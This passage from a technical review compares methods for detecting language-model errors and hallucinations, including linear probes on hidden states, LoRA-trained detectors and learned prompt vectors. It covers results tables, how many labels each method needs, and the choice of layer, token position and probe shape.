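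Every token in a fabricated item got the label "wrong", which is often too broad. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong. Training therefore began with a loss on each token and gradually shifted to a loss on the highest score within each item. Under the second loss, one high-scoring token is enough in a fabricated item, but every token in a supported item should score low. The linear probe and the LoRA detector shared this loss, the training answers (about 25,000 for the two main models) and the position of the linear head, 95% of the way up the model. The LoRA detector differed only in its adapters and a small penalty that preserved the model's ability to predict text.

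The table gives the AUROC on each test set, with recall at a 10% false positive rate in brackets. Neither detector was trained on HealthBench (medical conversations) or MATH (mathematics problems).

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, linear | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B, linear | Llama-3.3-70B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 (0.588) | 0.894 (0.680) | 0.867 (0.645) | 0.905 (0.723) |
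| LongFact++ | 0.868 (0.621) | 0.904 (0.705) | 0.894 (0.697) | 0.927 (0.779) |
| HealthBench | 0.856 (0.584) | 0.896 (0.680) | 0.873 (0.648) | 0.906 (0.712) |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 (0.765) | 0.965 (0.906) | 0.948 (0.859) | 0.983 (0.949) |
| MATH | 0.845 (0.574) | 0.885 (0.691) | 0.864 (0.688) | 0.875 (0.648) |

The LoRA detector had the higher AUROC in all ten comparisons. A rise from 0.867 to 0.905 means that the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 13.3% to 9.5%, or by more than a quarter. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, that share fell by two thirds for the larger model. Obeso and colleagues also trained detectors for three other models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, with only 2,000 labelled answers each. For these models, the LoRA detectors' AUROC on LongFact was higher by 0.04 to 0.06.

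The linear probe beat LoRA on one measure, recall on MATH with the 70-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence that the probe is better in that setting, because the test had 500 problems, and if the model got a quarter of them wrong, the gap would be about five answers. With the smaller model, LoRA had clearly better recall on the same problems. The results suggest that LoRA's benefit may be smaller on tasks unlike the training data, although it was about as large on HealthBench as on LongFact.

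Errors in the labels are a more serious concern. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia text, their labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. The same system labelled the training and test answers, so a flexible detector could score higher by learning its consistent errors. That can't explain all of LoRA's advantage, because LoRA also led on TriviaQA, where the labels came from known answers. The TriviaQA test was unusually clean, however, because it included only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

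Obeso and colleagues also tried a method close to LoRA + Prompt, but got a very different result from Kapoor and colleagues. They asked each model whether a particular sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination. Prompting alone gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training adapters to answer "Yes" or "No" improved these scores only marginally. Their LoRA detectors with a linear head did much better on the same long-form sentences.

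So changing the weights alone isn't enough. One possible reason is that a linear head on every token gets a label where the error occurs, while a yes-or-no question gives one label for a whole sentence. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt or training set might have narrowed the gap. Kapoor and colleagues' success with the question format may also depend on the shorter answers in their data.

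### The same linear probe before and after training

*HARISSA* comes closest to isolating the effect of retraining on the hidden states. It adds adapters to the attention matrices of Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open model, and trains them with temporary linear heads at the end of the question and the end of the answer. It then discards the heads and fits new logistic regression probes to the retrained model, and the same kind of probe to the original model for comparison. Both detectors are linear, so the main difference between them is whether the hidden states have changed.

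The test questions were all multiple-choice and covered medical exams (MedQA and MedMCQA) and general reasoning (BBH). The model answered each question once directly and once after a long stretch of reasoning. The table shows results for the probe at the end of the answer and the share of questions the model got right.

| Test and way of answering | AUROC, original | AUROC, retrained | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, retrained |
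|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.716 | 0.840 | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| MedQA, with reasoning | 0.812 | 0.818 | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.680 | 0.759 | 63.0% | 63.6% |
| MedMCQA, with reasoning | 0.716 | 0.746 | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| BBH, direct | 0.752 | 0.914 | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| BBH, with reasoning | 0.852 | 0.928 | 89.1% | 90.6% |

The probe improved in every row, by as much as 0.16, while the model's accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.7 points. Retraining hardly improved the model's answers, but it made mistakes much easier to detect from the hidden states. This is consistent with the argument for training through the model, and it also shows that a linear probe can work very well when training has prepared the hidden states for it.

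The gains were largest for direct answers. A model that reasons at length may already do some of the checking that the adapters would otherwise have to learn, although the two ways of answering also produce different wrong answers. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because the table comes from single training runs and disagrees with the paper's main text. The table implies average gains of about 0.07 on MedQA, 0.05 on MedMCQA and 0.12 on BBH, while the main text gives 0.12, 0.06 and 0.09.

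Retraining raised the probe's AUROC by less than 0.05 on every test when the probe was applied at the end of the question. This is unsurprising, since the model has not yet produced an answer to check.

The practical benefit is harder to judge. *HARISSA* uses the probes to decide when the model should reason before answering. On MedQA, the system with retrained states led the frozen version by 2.5 points and was faster (33.0 seconds per question against 36.5). On MedMCQA it led by 5.5 points but took almost five times as long, because the frozen version rarely triggered reasoning. In a separate test, where the system selected among four model sizes, the frozen version was 7 points more accurate on MedMCQA but took 1.7 times as long. Much of the difference on MedMCQA therefore reflects how much time each system spent rather than how well it detected errors.

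### Which part of the training helps

Fine-tuning for some other purpose doesn't reliably help a probe. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that ordinary parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA, improved detectors based on a model's confidence or the consistency of its answers, but had inconsistent effects on linear probes. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, probes were slightly worse at detecting mistakes in models fine-tuned to use software tools than in general-purpose models, by about 0.05 AUROC. A comparison of two models built from the same Llama base found a difference in the same direction. The training in HARISSA and in Obeso and colleagues' detectors therefore seems to help because it uses correctness labels, which train the model to compute something that its other training doesn't require.

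Training through the model can also help without changing the model's weights. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) inserts a few learned vectors into the input, as if they were extra words, and trains them together with a linear probe. The gradient passes through the frozen model to reach these vectors. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, five vectors and the probe have about 25,000 trainable parameters, fewer than a rank-8 adapter on a single large matrix.

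Mrykhin and Malykh tested this on three sizes of Qwen3 and three datasets, and it reliably beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of the nine combinations. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia, from 0.704 to 0.783 on mathematical word problems and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medical questions. The exception was the smallest model on medical questions, where both methods were close to guessing. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since they also searched for the best number and position of the vectors, but chose only the layer for the linear probe.

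On trivia questions, the ordinary probe did no better on larger models (0.766, 0.762 and 0.755), but the version with learned vectors did (0.793, 0.856 and 0.868). The models make different mistakes, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that larger models have more usable evidence of their errors and that an ordinary linear probe misses it.

The vectors usually worked best at the beginning of the input, where they could influence every later hidden state. Placing them only at the end was best in just one of the nine combinations. The end should have been a good place for them if the only problem were that the evidence had not been gathered at the last token, so changing how the model reads the whole text seems to help too. In eight of the nine combinations, a probe with learned vectors used before the model had answered beat an ordinary probe on the finished answer.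 HARISSA's gains at the end of the question were small by contrast, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why.

### Gathering the evidence outside the model

A more flexible classifier on the same frozen state usually does little better than a linear probe, which suggests that flexibility alone doesn't explain why adapters win. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a small neural network and logistic regression differed by only about 0.001 AUROC, and the gap in Aiersilan's tests was also tiny. But the linear probes in these tests already scored above 0.9, which left little room for improvement. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small neural network beat linear probes at labelling individual tokens.

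Collecting more evidence from the frozen model may be better than using adapters. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) describes BEATRICE, a detector that combines hidden states with token probabilities, the lengths of the model's internal vectors and the distribution of its attention. All four come from a single run of the model, and the researchers search for the best combination. The detector can therefore use evidence scattered across the model, but its designers still have to choose which signals to give it.

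*ReProbe* (2025) trains a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, on a frozen model's internal states. Its attention lets it make comparisons that a linear probe can't, such as the one between the chemist's two dates. With fewer than 10 million weights, the small transformer judged reasoning steps as well as or better than process reward models (language models fine-tuned to score each step of a solution) up to 810 times its size.

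This result comes closest to reversing the ranking, but the process reward models are separate systems, not retrained copies of the model whose states ReProbe uses. Obeso and colleagues, HARISSA, and Mrykhin and Malykh used the same model for both detectors, and in their experiments training through the model gave the higher AUROC on every kind of question included in its training. ReProbe does challenge the explanation for that advantage. Its success is consistent with the idea that a detector has to combine scattered evidence, but it suggests that a separate network can do this without changing the original model.

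## How many labelled answers each method needs

In the experiments that favour training through the model, Kapoor and colleagues had about 20,000 graded answers, and Obeso and colleagues had about 25,000 long ones for their two main models. A developer with a new model or an unusual subject may have only a few hundred, because grading an answer takes an expert or a stronger model. If probes need fewer labels, they could be the better choice for that developer even though they perform worse with 20,000.

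### What the parameter counts suggest

A linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, counting the constant. Rank-8 LoRA adds 65,536 parameters to each 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. For two such matrices in each of 32 layers, that makes

2 × 32 × 65,536 = 4,194,304

or about 1,000 times as many as the probe has. A detector with more parameters can fit more patterns, including patterns that occur in the training answers by chance, and it usually takes more labels to rule those out.

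This is only a tendency, partly because even the probe often has more parameters than there are labels. A flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate up to 4,097 hidden states perfectly, however they are labelled. With 1,000 labelled answers, either detector could therefore score perfectly in training without learning anything useful. Whether this happens depends on how training limits the weights and how the hidden states are arranged.

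The difference-of-means direction shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose there are N labelled answers, half of them wrong. Within each class, the hidden states scatter equally in d independent directions, and the two class averages are two standard deviations apart. The cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect estimate, is then roughly

1 / √(1 + d/N)

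The probe in this example has 4,097 parameters, but the number of labels it needs depends on how many directions the states scatter in. If they scatter in all 4,096 directions, 50 labels give an AUROC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing, and 1,000 labels give 0.73. If they scatter in only 50 directions, 50 labels give 0.84 and 1,000 give 0.92, which is about the highest possible here.

Real hidden states seem closer to the easier case. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trains linear probes to predict whether a model needs an external tool for a request. With 90 labels, the probes had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 across six models. With 450 labels, the range was 0.88 to 0.94, and doubling that number of labels added at most 0.02.

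Probes with equal numbers of parameters can need different amounts of data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Two of their designs each use a single weight vector of the same size, but one averages all token scores equally and the other counts high-scoring tokens more. The equal average did better on small training sets, and the weighted average overtook it with more data.

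### Why LoRA can learn from few labels

LoRA trains millions of parameters, but it starts from a model that already represents the meaning of the question and the answer. Training on a few hundred labels only has to adjust how the model uses that information. Small training steps and early stopping keep the fine-tuned model close to the original.

Putting the task into words can also help when labels are scarce. A new classification head starts with arbitrary weights, whereas a model that reads "Is the answer correct?" already associates "yes" and "no" with relevant meanings. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of full fine-tuning on 11 text classification tasks, such as recognising positive reviews, using RoBERTa-large, an older language model that fills in blanks. One version added a new head, and the other trained the model to complete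 a sentence with a word that stood for the class. The second version's average accuracy was 4.1 points higher with 64 training labels but only 0.4 points higher with 8,192.

This head start depends on the model giving sensible answers before fine-tuning. When asked whether sentences were grammatical, RoBERTa was 45% accurate before fine-tuning, while always choosing the more common class would have scored 69%. With 16 labelled examples per class, fine-tuning through the prompt reached 58%, compared with 70% for fine-tuning with a new classification head.

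Error detection may be closer to the grammar test than to the reviews, since untrained models do poorly at judging their own open-ended answers. Yet Kapoor and colleagues found the correctness question important even with 20,000 labels, when a head start should matter little. The question may help for another reason, such as giving the model more tokens to process the answer.

### How fine-tuned detectors improve with data

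Kapoor and colleagues also trained fine-tuned detectors on between 200 and 20,000 graded answers and tested them on open-ended exam questions. Detectors trained on about 1,000 answers beat prompting and sampling, and did nearly as well as those trained on 20,000. AUROC and calibration kept improving with more data, but more slowly after about 5,000 answers. There is no matching curve for their frozen probe, so the result shows that LoRA fine-tuning can work with 1,000 labels, but it doesn't show that a probe would need fewer.

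The total number of labels was also somewhat higher, because another 2,000 graded answers were set aside for temperature scaling. This method divides the detector's raw scores by one constant, which makes its probabilities more accurate but does not improve the AUROC.

*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results from fine-tuning DeBERTa to judge the text. It measures performance with F1, which combines the share of hallucinations the detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. F1 was 0.01 with 2,100 examples, 0.70 with 5,300, 0.82 with about 10,500 and 0.95 with 21,000. The paper concludes that about 5,000 examples are enough for a usable detector, although adding more still raised F1 considerably.

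An F1 of 0.01 means the detector caught almost nothing, but this may be because training failed rather than because 2,100 labels contain too little information. If every run made the same number of passes over its data, the smallest run had a tenth as many training steps as the largest. Uddin and colleagues avoided this problem by training for about the same number of steps at every size. With 64 labels, their fully fine-tuned RoBERTa with a new head averaged 88% accuracy, though on easier tasks.

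### The direction that needed only 50 questions

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used only 50 labelled questions, which is unusually few for error detection. For each multiple-choice science question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong options from the hidden state of the right one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then answered each new question by picking the option furthest along it. Using 100 questions instead of 50 left accuracy at 60.6% for a small Qwen model and lowered it from 67.8% to 65.6% for a small Gemma model. That drop is 11 of the 500 test questions, so it may be chance.

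Fifty questions with four options each supply 200 labelled hidden states, so this is more labelled data than it sounds. As in Aiersilan's tests, the options came from the benchmark rather than from the model's own answers.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's output uses. Their direction beat the model's own probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gains were 38 to 52 points when they computed the direction from 50 such questions.

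A weak baseline may explain part of these gains. It scored each option by the average log-probability of its words, and Qwen-2.5-7B answered only 48% of the science questions correctly with this method.

A flat learning curve also doesn't mean that the detector is good. When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to separate correct options from incorrect ones across all the science questions, the AUROC for a small Qwen model was only 0.693. A curve can flatten because the detector has learned everything useful or because the method can't use more data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes such a limit for probes that monitor safety problems. With more labels, the error (one minus the AUROC) fell towards a floor. For larger models, the floor was lower and the error fell faster. Past a certain point, a developer with a probe would gain more from a larger model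 than from more labels.

### Both methods on the same labels

Uddin and colleagues offer the closest comparison of the two methods at different data sizes, because they used the same model and labelled examples for both. The table shows average accuracy on their 11 tasks. Their own method, the "combined frozen classifier", runs each text through the model 17 times with different prompts and combines up to 216 summaries of the hidden states with the model's word predictions.

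| Training labels | Linear probe | Linear probe after a prompt | LoRA with a new head | Full fine-tuning through a prompt | Combined frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 77.3% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| 512 | 87.2% | 90.1% | 93.4% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| 8,192 | 91.3% | 92.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% | 95.0% |

LoRA beat the ordinary linear probe at every number of labels tested. Its lead was largest with the fewest labels, at 11.0 points with 64 labels compared with 3.3 points with 8,192, even though LoRA trains more parameters and so might have been expected to need more labels. Adding a prompt removed most of the probe's disadvantage at 64 labels, so its main problem there seems to have been the hidden state it was given.

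The combined classifier's results suggest that frozen features help most when labels are scarce. Its lead over LoRA was 2.9 points with 64 labels and about 0.4 with 512 or 8,192. But it is far more complex than a linear probe, and the researchers developed it using the same 11 tasks on which these leads were measured. On six other tasks, its average lead over LoRA was 1.1 points with 512 labels and 0.2 with 8,192, and neither lead was statistically conclusive.

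LoRA was also less reliable. In the main experiments, with 512 labels or more, 20 of 264 LoRA runs did little better than always choosing the most common class. With 64 labels, repeated runs varied widely on some tasks. The researchers could discard bad runs because they had a separate set of labelled examples for choosing settings, usually 1,024, which someone with only 64 labels in total would not have.

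McKenzie and colleagues also varied the amount of data for both methods. Their probes needed about as much data as a fully fine-tuned model with one billion parameters, and less data than one with eight billion. But the probes used hidden states from a model with 70 billion parameters, so the probes' advantage may come from the larger model.

Neither experiment tested the detection of model errors, and the others don't show how many labelled answers fine-tuned classifiers need to overtake probes at that task. In Obeso and colleagues' results, LoRA detectors still beat linear probes with 2,000 labelled answers, so if probes win with less data on long factual answers, they probably do so below that number. Each of those answers contained many labelled names, dates and citations, though, so 2,000 short answers would provide much less information.

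### What a label is worth

A thousand labelled answers are less useful if few of them are wrong. For a difference-of-means direction, the uncertainty depends on 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 graded answers include 50 errors and are about as useful as 190 answers split evenly. More accurate models therefore require more labels. Gemma made mistakes on only about 1% of three-digit sums, so finding 400 wrong answers for a balanced dataset takes roughly 40,000 sums. Checking 40,000 medical answers would take much more work than checking that many sums.

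Grading mistakes make the labels even less useful. If a share e of the labels in a balanced dataset are wrong at random, the measured difference between the two averages shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size. Its direction stays the same, but N labels are only about as useful as (1 − 2e)²N correct ones. With 15% of labels wrong, 1,000 are about as useful as 490 correct ones. More data can make up for random mistakes, but if the grader consistently makes the same mistake, such as accepting any answer that sounds confident, the detector learns that mistake more thoroughly as the dataset grows.

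Labels also help more when they resemble the cases the detector will meet. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on other datasets, mostly real ones. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the results, and the GPT-4o conversations were still useful with 256 target examples. The researchers did not try this with their fine-tuned models, so it isn't known which method adapts better to a few new labels. Variety in the training set also matters, mainly for performance on new tasks.

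### An experiment that would find the crossing point

*Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) compared LoRA on a small model with logistic regression on word and character counts, rather than with a probe. Both methods were trained on 50 to 587 labelled emails, with each smaller set contained in the next, and the test set and predictions were fixed in advance. For sorting emails by type, LoRA was 19 points behind with 50 labels and 4.5 points ahead with 300. For three yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an email needed a reply, LoRA's average accuracy never caught up with logistic regression's. The crossover for email type is uncertain because the test set had only 135 emails.

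For model errors, the experiment would start with one language model's answers, graded by a method that people had checked. Researchers would draw nested training sets of 50 to 20,000 answers, repeat the draw several times, and train a difference-of-means direction, a logistic regression probe and a LoRA detector on each set. They would run the probe and LoRA with and without a correctness question, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the adapters. Any labels used to choose a layer, a learning rate or a stopping point would count towards the total.

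The test set would have to be large. With 1,000 test answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.014, so the test could miss a gap of 0.02 between the methods. Lucca's results suggest repeating the comparison on several kinds of question, because one method might overtake the other as labels are added on trivia but not on mathematics.

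## Which layer, which token and what shape of probe

A developer with enough labelled answers still has to choose which hidden states to give the probe. Even a short answer produces more than a thousand hidden states, and most probes use only one. A LoRA detector depends less on this choice, because training can move information to wherever the classification head takes its input. If researchers compare LoRA with a poorly placed probe, LoRA may perform better because of the probe's placement rather than the method.

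### Choosing a layer

The standard procedure is to divide the labelled answers into three parts. Researchers train a probe at every layer on the first part, compare the probes on the second (the validation data) and measure only the best one on the third (the test data). If they instead choose the layer with the best test score, they make the probe look better than it is.

Suppose the probes at all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.80 and the test set contains 40 wrong and 40 correct answers. Chance alone will put each measured AUROC off by about 0.05. Neighbouring layers tend to be off in the same direction, so the 32 layers might amount to only four independent tries. The best of four would still measure about 0.85 on average, which is 0.05 too high. With 1,000 test answers, it would be only 0.014 too high.

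Aiersilan's results may include some of this bias. Each test set had about 80 answers, and the reported layer is the one with the highest average AUROC over three training runs, apparently on those same answers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* used 4,135 to 20,000 examples per dataset. When the analysis was repeated with layer selection more strictly separated from testing, the AUROC changed by at most 0.010.

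Choosing a layer with validation data doesn't guarantee a good one either. For the smallest Llama model that Armstrong and colleagues tested, the validation questions led to layer 9 of 16, where their direction picked the right option for 44.7% of the test questions. At layer 12 it would have done so for 53.2%.

Choosing a poor layer can substantially reduce a probe's performance. The table shows the AUROC of linear probes in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. HaluEval and FaithDial are dialogue datasets.

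| Layer | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Middle | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Best for each model and dataset | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

Other studies also found the best layers around the middle of the network or a little later. Armstrong and colleagues found them at 56% to 70% of the model's depth, but tested no layers much shallower than that. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found that probes on three small models worked best about halfway through the network. Aiersilan places the best layers in the second half of the network, although the paper's own figures are 44% to 56% for Llama and Mistral and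 68% to 89% for Qwen. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* also found later peaks in Qwen (64%) than in Llama and Mistral (38% to 50%).

The best layer also depends on the classifier. When Bhandari and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.2-3B, the best layer on validation data was 14 for a small neural network, 20 for logistic regression and 26 for a difference-of-means direction. A developer who copies a layer number from another study may therefore get a worse probe than that study did.

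Trying every layer is usually practical. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* proposes Bayesian optimisation as a shortcut. This method trains probes at a few layers, estimates how performance varies with depth and tries the most promising layer next. It could save time when each probe is slow to train, but it would save little with logistic regression. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, scoring all the layers on 5,000 examples took about 30 seconds.

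### How much of LoRA's lead the layer could explain

The two studies that make the best-known case for training through the model both placed their probes in late layers. Kapoor and colleagues used the last layer, and Obeso and colleagues used the layer 95% of the way up, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The final layers prepare the next-token prediction, so they may hold less information about whether the answer was right.

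In the table above, the average AUROC of linear probes was 0.034 higher at the best layer than at the last layer, and 0.018 higher than at three quarters of the way up. On long factual answers, LoRA beat Obeso and colleagues' linear probes, which were placed 95% of the way up, by about 0.04. If that placement also lowered AUROC by between 0.018 and 0.034, moving the probes to a better layer would remove between 45% and 85% of LoRA's lead. This estimate is rough because the table covers short answers supplied by benchmarks, while Obeso and colleagues were looking for invented details in the models' own long answers. LoRA might also improve with its head at a different layer.

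Using the last layer may have hurt Kapoor and colleagues' small neural network just as much. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* tested a similar network on the chat versions of its models, and the network's AUROC rose from 0.908 at the last layer to 0.950 at the best one.

A poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of training through the model. Mrykhin and Malykh chose the best layer for their linear probe, and their learned input vectors still beat it in most of their tests.

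### Reading the answer where it is given

Most probes take the hidden state at the last token, since it is the only one that can reflect the entire answer. Orgad and colleagues found that this is often a poor choice. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continues, its last token may come long after "Hartford", the word that makes the answer right or wrong. They define the exact answer tokens as the ones that would change the answer's correctness if altered.

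They trained linear probes at several positions and used validation data to choose the best layer for each. The table gives the AUROC for the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to.

| Position of the probe | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, maths | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
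| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Next-to-last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Probing at the exact answer worked best every time, though its lead over the last token ranged from 0.02 for Llama on trivia to 0.18 for Mistral on mathematics. On trivia, probing Mistral's last token worked worse than probing the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Errors became harder to detect after the start of the response, as the model wrote its introductory words, and were easiest to detect at the exact answer. This pattern held for nearly all of the ten datasets and four models.

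Orgad and colleagues used a language model to extract the exact answer from each response, so their detector no longer has a probe's advantage of running while the model writes with almost no extra computation. Some of the benefit comes from knowing which tokens contain the answer. On Mistral's mathematics answers, a score based on the lowest-scoring output token, which needs no probe, rose from 0.51 to 0.71 when they applied it only to the exact answer. On Winobias, the same change lowered it from 0.59 to 0.53.

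*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tested the final token, the last token of the exact answer and the token just before it, and found consistent trends at all three. This is compatible with Orgad and colleagues' findings, because the same trends can appear at positions where the probes differ in accuracy.

Kapoor and colleagues' probe used the end of the proposed answer, which may have held it back, especially if the models kept writing after giving the key word. Token choice is less likely to explain why LoRA did better than the probe in Obeso and colleagues' results, because they scored the names, dates and citations directly.

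A probe trained at one position may also fail at another. Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained their probes at that word. When they applied the neural network probe to the end of the answer instead, it had an AUROC of 0.70 on Gemma-2-2b but was no better than guessing on the other two models.

### Combining tokens and layers

A detector can combine several tokens instead of relying on one, most simply by averaging. For a linear probe, averaging the scores w·h + b over all tokens gives the same result as averaging the hidden states and scoring the average once. Averaging reduces noise but can hide an error that shows up at only one token. Suppose one token in an answer scores 4 and nine others score −1. The average is −0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.38. Taking the maximum instead gives 4, or a probability of 0.98.

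Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on long answers, because they have more chances to produce a high score. If each token in a correct answer independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, the detector will wrongly flag 10% of ten-token answers and 87% of 200-token ones. Obeso and colleagues limited this problem on factual text by taking the maximum within a single name, date or citation. Their mathematics problems had no such items, so they took the maximum over the whole solution.

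Attention pooling lies between the two. It learns a second vector, q, which determines how much each token counts:

a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j)

The probe then scores the weighted average Σ a_t h_t. If training gives the one suspicious token in the example 90% of the weight, the score is 3.5 and the probability is 0.97. This doubles the number of parameters. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) uses this kind of probe to check whether a model's output is faithful to material in the prompt.

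A detector can also combine several layers. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* trains two probes per layer, one on the attention output and one on the feed-forward output, and then fits a logistic regression to their predictions. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* proposes a simpler method called LayerMix, which uses the training data to find the five best layers, trains a logistic regression probe on each and averages the probes' predictions.

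LayerMix had an average AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer and 0.944 for an average over all layers. Its main benefit is therefore protection against a bad choice of layer. More elaborate combinations did worse. A small transformer that learned to weight the layers reached 0.928, and logistic regression on three layers joined into one long vector reached 0.870. One of those layers, the middle one, scored 0.941 by itself. The joined probe could have matched that score by giving the other two layers no weight, so it must have done worse because it fitted the extra parameters poorly, not because it lacked information.

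### The dispute over linearity

Even with a good layer and token, a linear probe will miss errors that don't fall on one side of a flat boundary. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* argues that this hardly matters, because most of the signal is a single shift between the average hidden states of true and false answers. Scoring answers along this direction alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834, while logistic regression, which can use every direction, reached 0.952.

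The paper attributes most of the remaining gap to correlations between the numbers in a hidden state. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes these into account by using the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together within each class. Like logistic regression, LDA can therefore use one number to cancel noise in another. The difficulty is that Σ has more than eight million distinct entries when a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so estimates from a few thousand examples are unreliable. Shrinkage helps by pulling the estimated correlations towards zero. LDA with shrinkage reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap. It is still a linear probe, so this part of the gap needs no curved boundary.

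The paper also reports that the AUROC of logistic regression fell to 0.499 when the researchers removed the mean-shift direction from the hidden states. This doesn't show that the signal has only one dimension, or that a non-linear classifier would find nothing in what remains. Removing that direction makes the two class averages equal, so the best weights for logistic regression on the training data are all zero. The same drop would happen for any property that a linear probe can detect.

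Logistic regression and a small neural network performed almost equally well across three models and three datasets, which is better evidence. But this result, like Aiersilan's similar one, comes from answers supplied by benchmarks.

Bhandari and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using the models' own answers. They sampled 32 responses to each of 20,000 trivia questions and trained a neural network with three hidden layers. On TriviaQA, the network had an AUROC of 0.759 on Gemma-2-2b, compared with 0.711 for LDA, the best linear probe. The gap was larger on Llama-3.2-3B (0.687 against 0.610) and Qwen2.5-3B (0.732 against 0.632).

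They also checked whether poor estimates of the covariance matrix could explain their result. Training LDA on the full 1.2 million examples instead of 20,000 closed 41% of the gap to the neural network on Llama and 25% on Qwen. With that much data, shrinking the covariance estimate raised the AUROC by at most 0.01, so the rest of the neural network's lead must have another cause.

One possible explanation is the task Bhandari and colleagues gave the probes. The probes had to predict whether the added word, "True" or "False", matched the answer's correctness, rather than whether the answer was correct. If the hidden state represents correctness by one number and the added word by another, a small neural network can check whether the two match, but a weighted sum can't. The network could therefore outperform the linear probe even if correctness itself were perfectly linear. Bhandari and colleagues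 acknowledge this possibility. Training both kinds of probe at the same token with plain "correct" and "incorrect" labels would help settle the question.

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* also tested linear probes on the chat versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, where the probes scored between 0.92 and 0.96. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, LDA scored only 0.61 and 0.63 on the same two models. The two experiments differ mainly in who wrote the answers and what the label meant.

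Whether the model wrote the answers itself seems to matter a great deal. In a small trial on 817 of Qwen2.5-7B's own answers to TruthfulQA questions, the direction fitted to supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The direction fitted to the model's own answers was almost at right angles to it. A linear direction might still separate the model's own errors from its correct answers, but evidence from supplied answers can't establish that.

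The one result on long answers is hard to interpret. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.953 for a neural network and 0.902 for a linear probe on LongFact. Its accuracy column has the same figures to four decimal places, so one of the columns is probably wrong. Recall at a 10% false positive rate was much closer, at 0.702 and 0.689.

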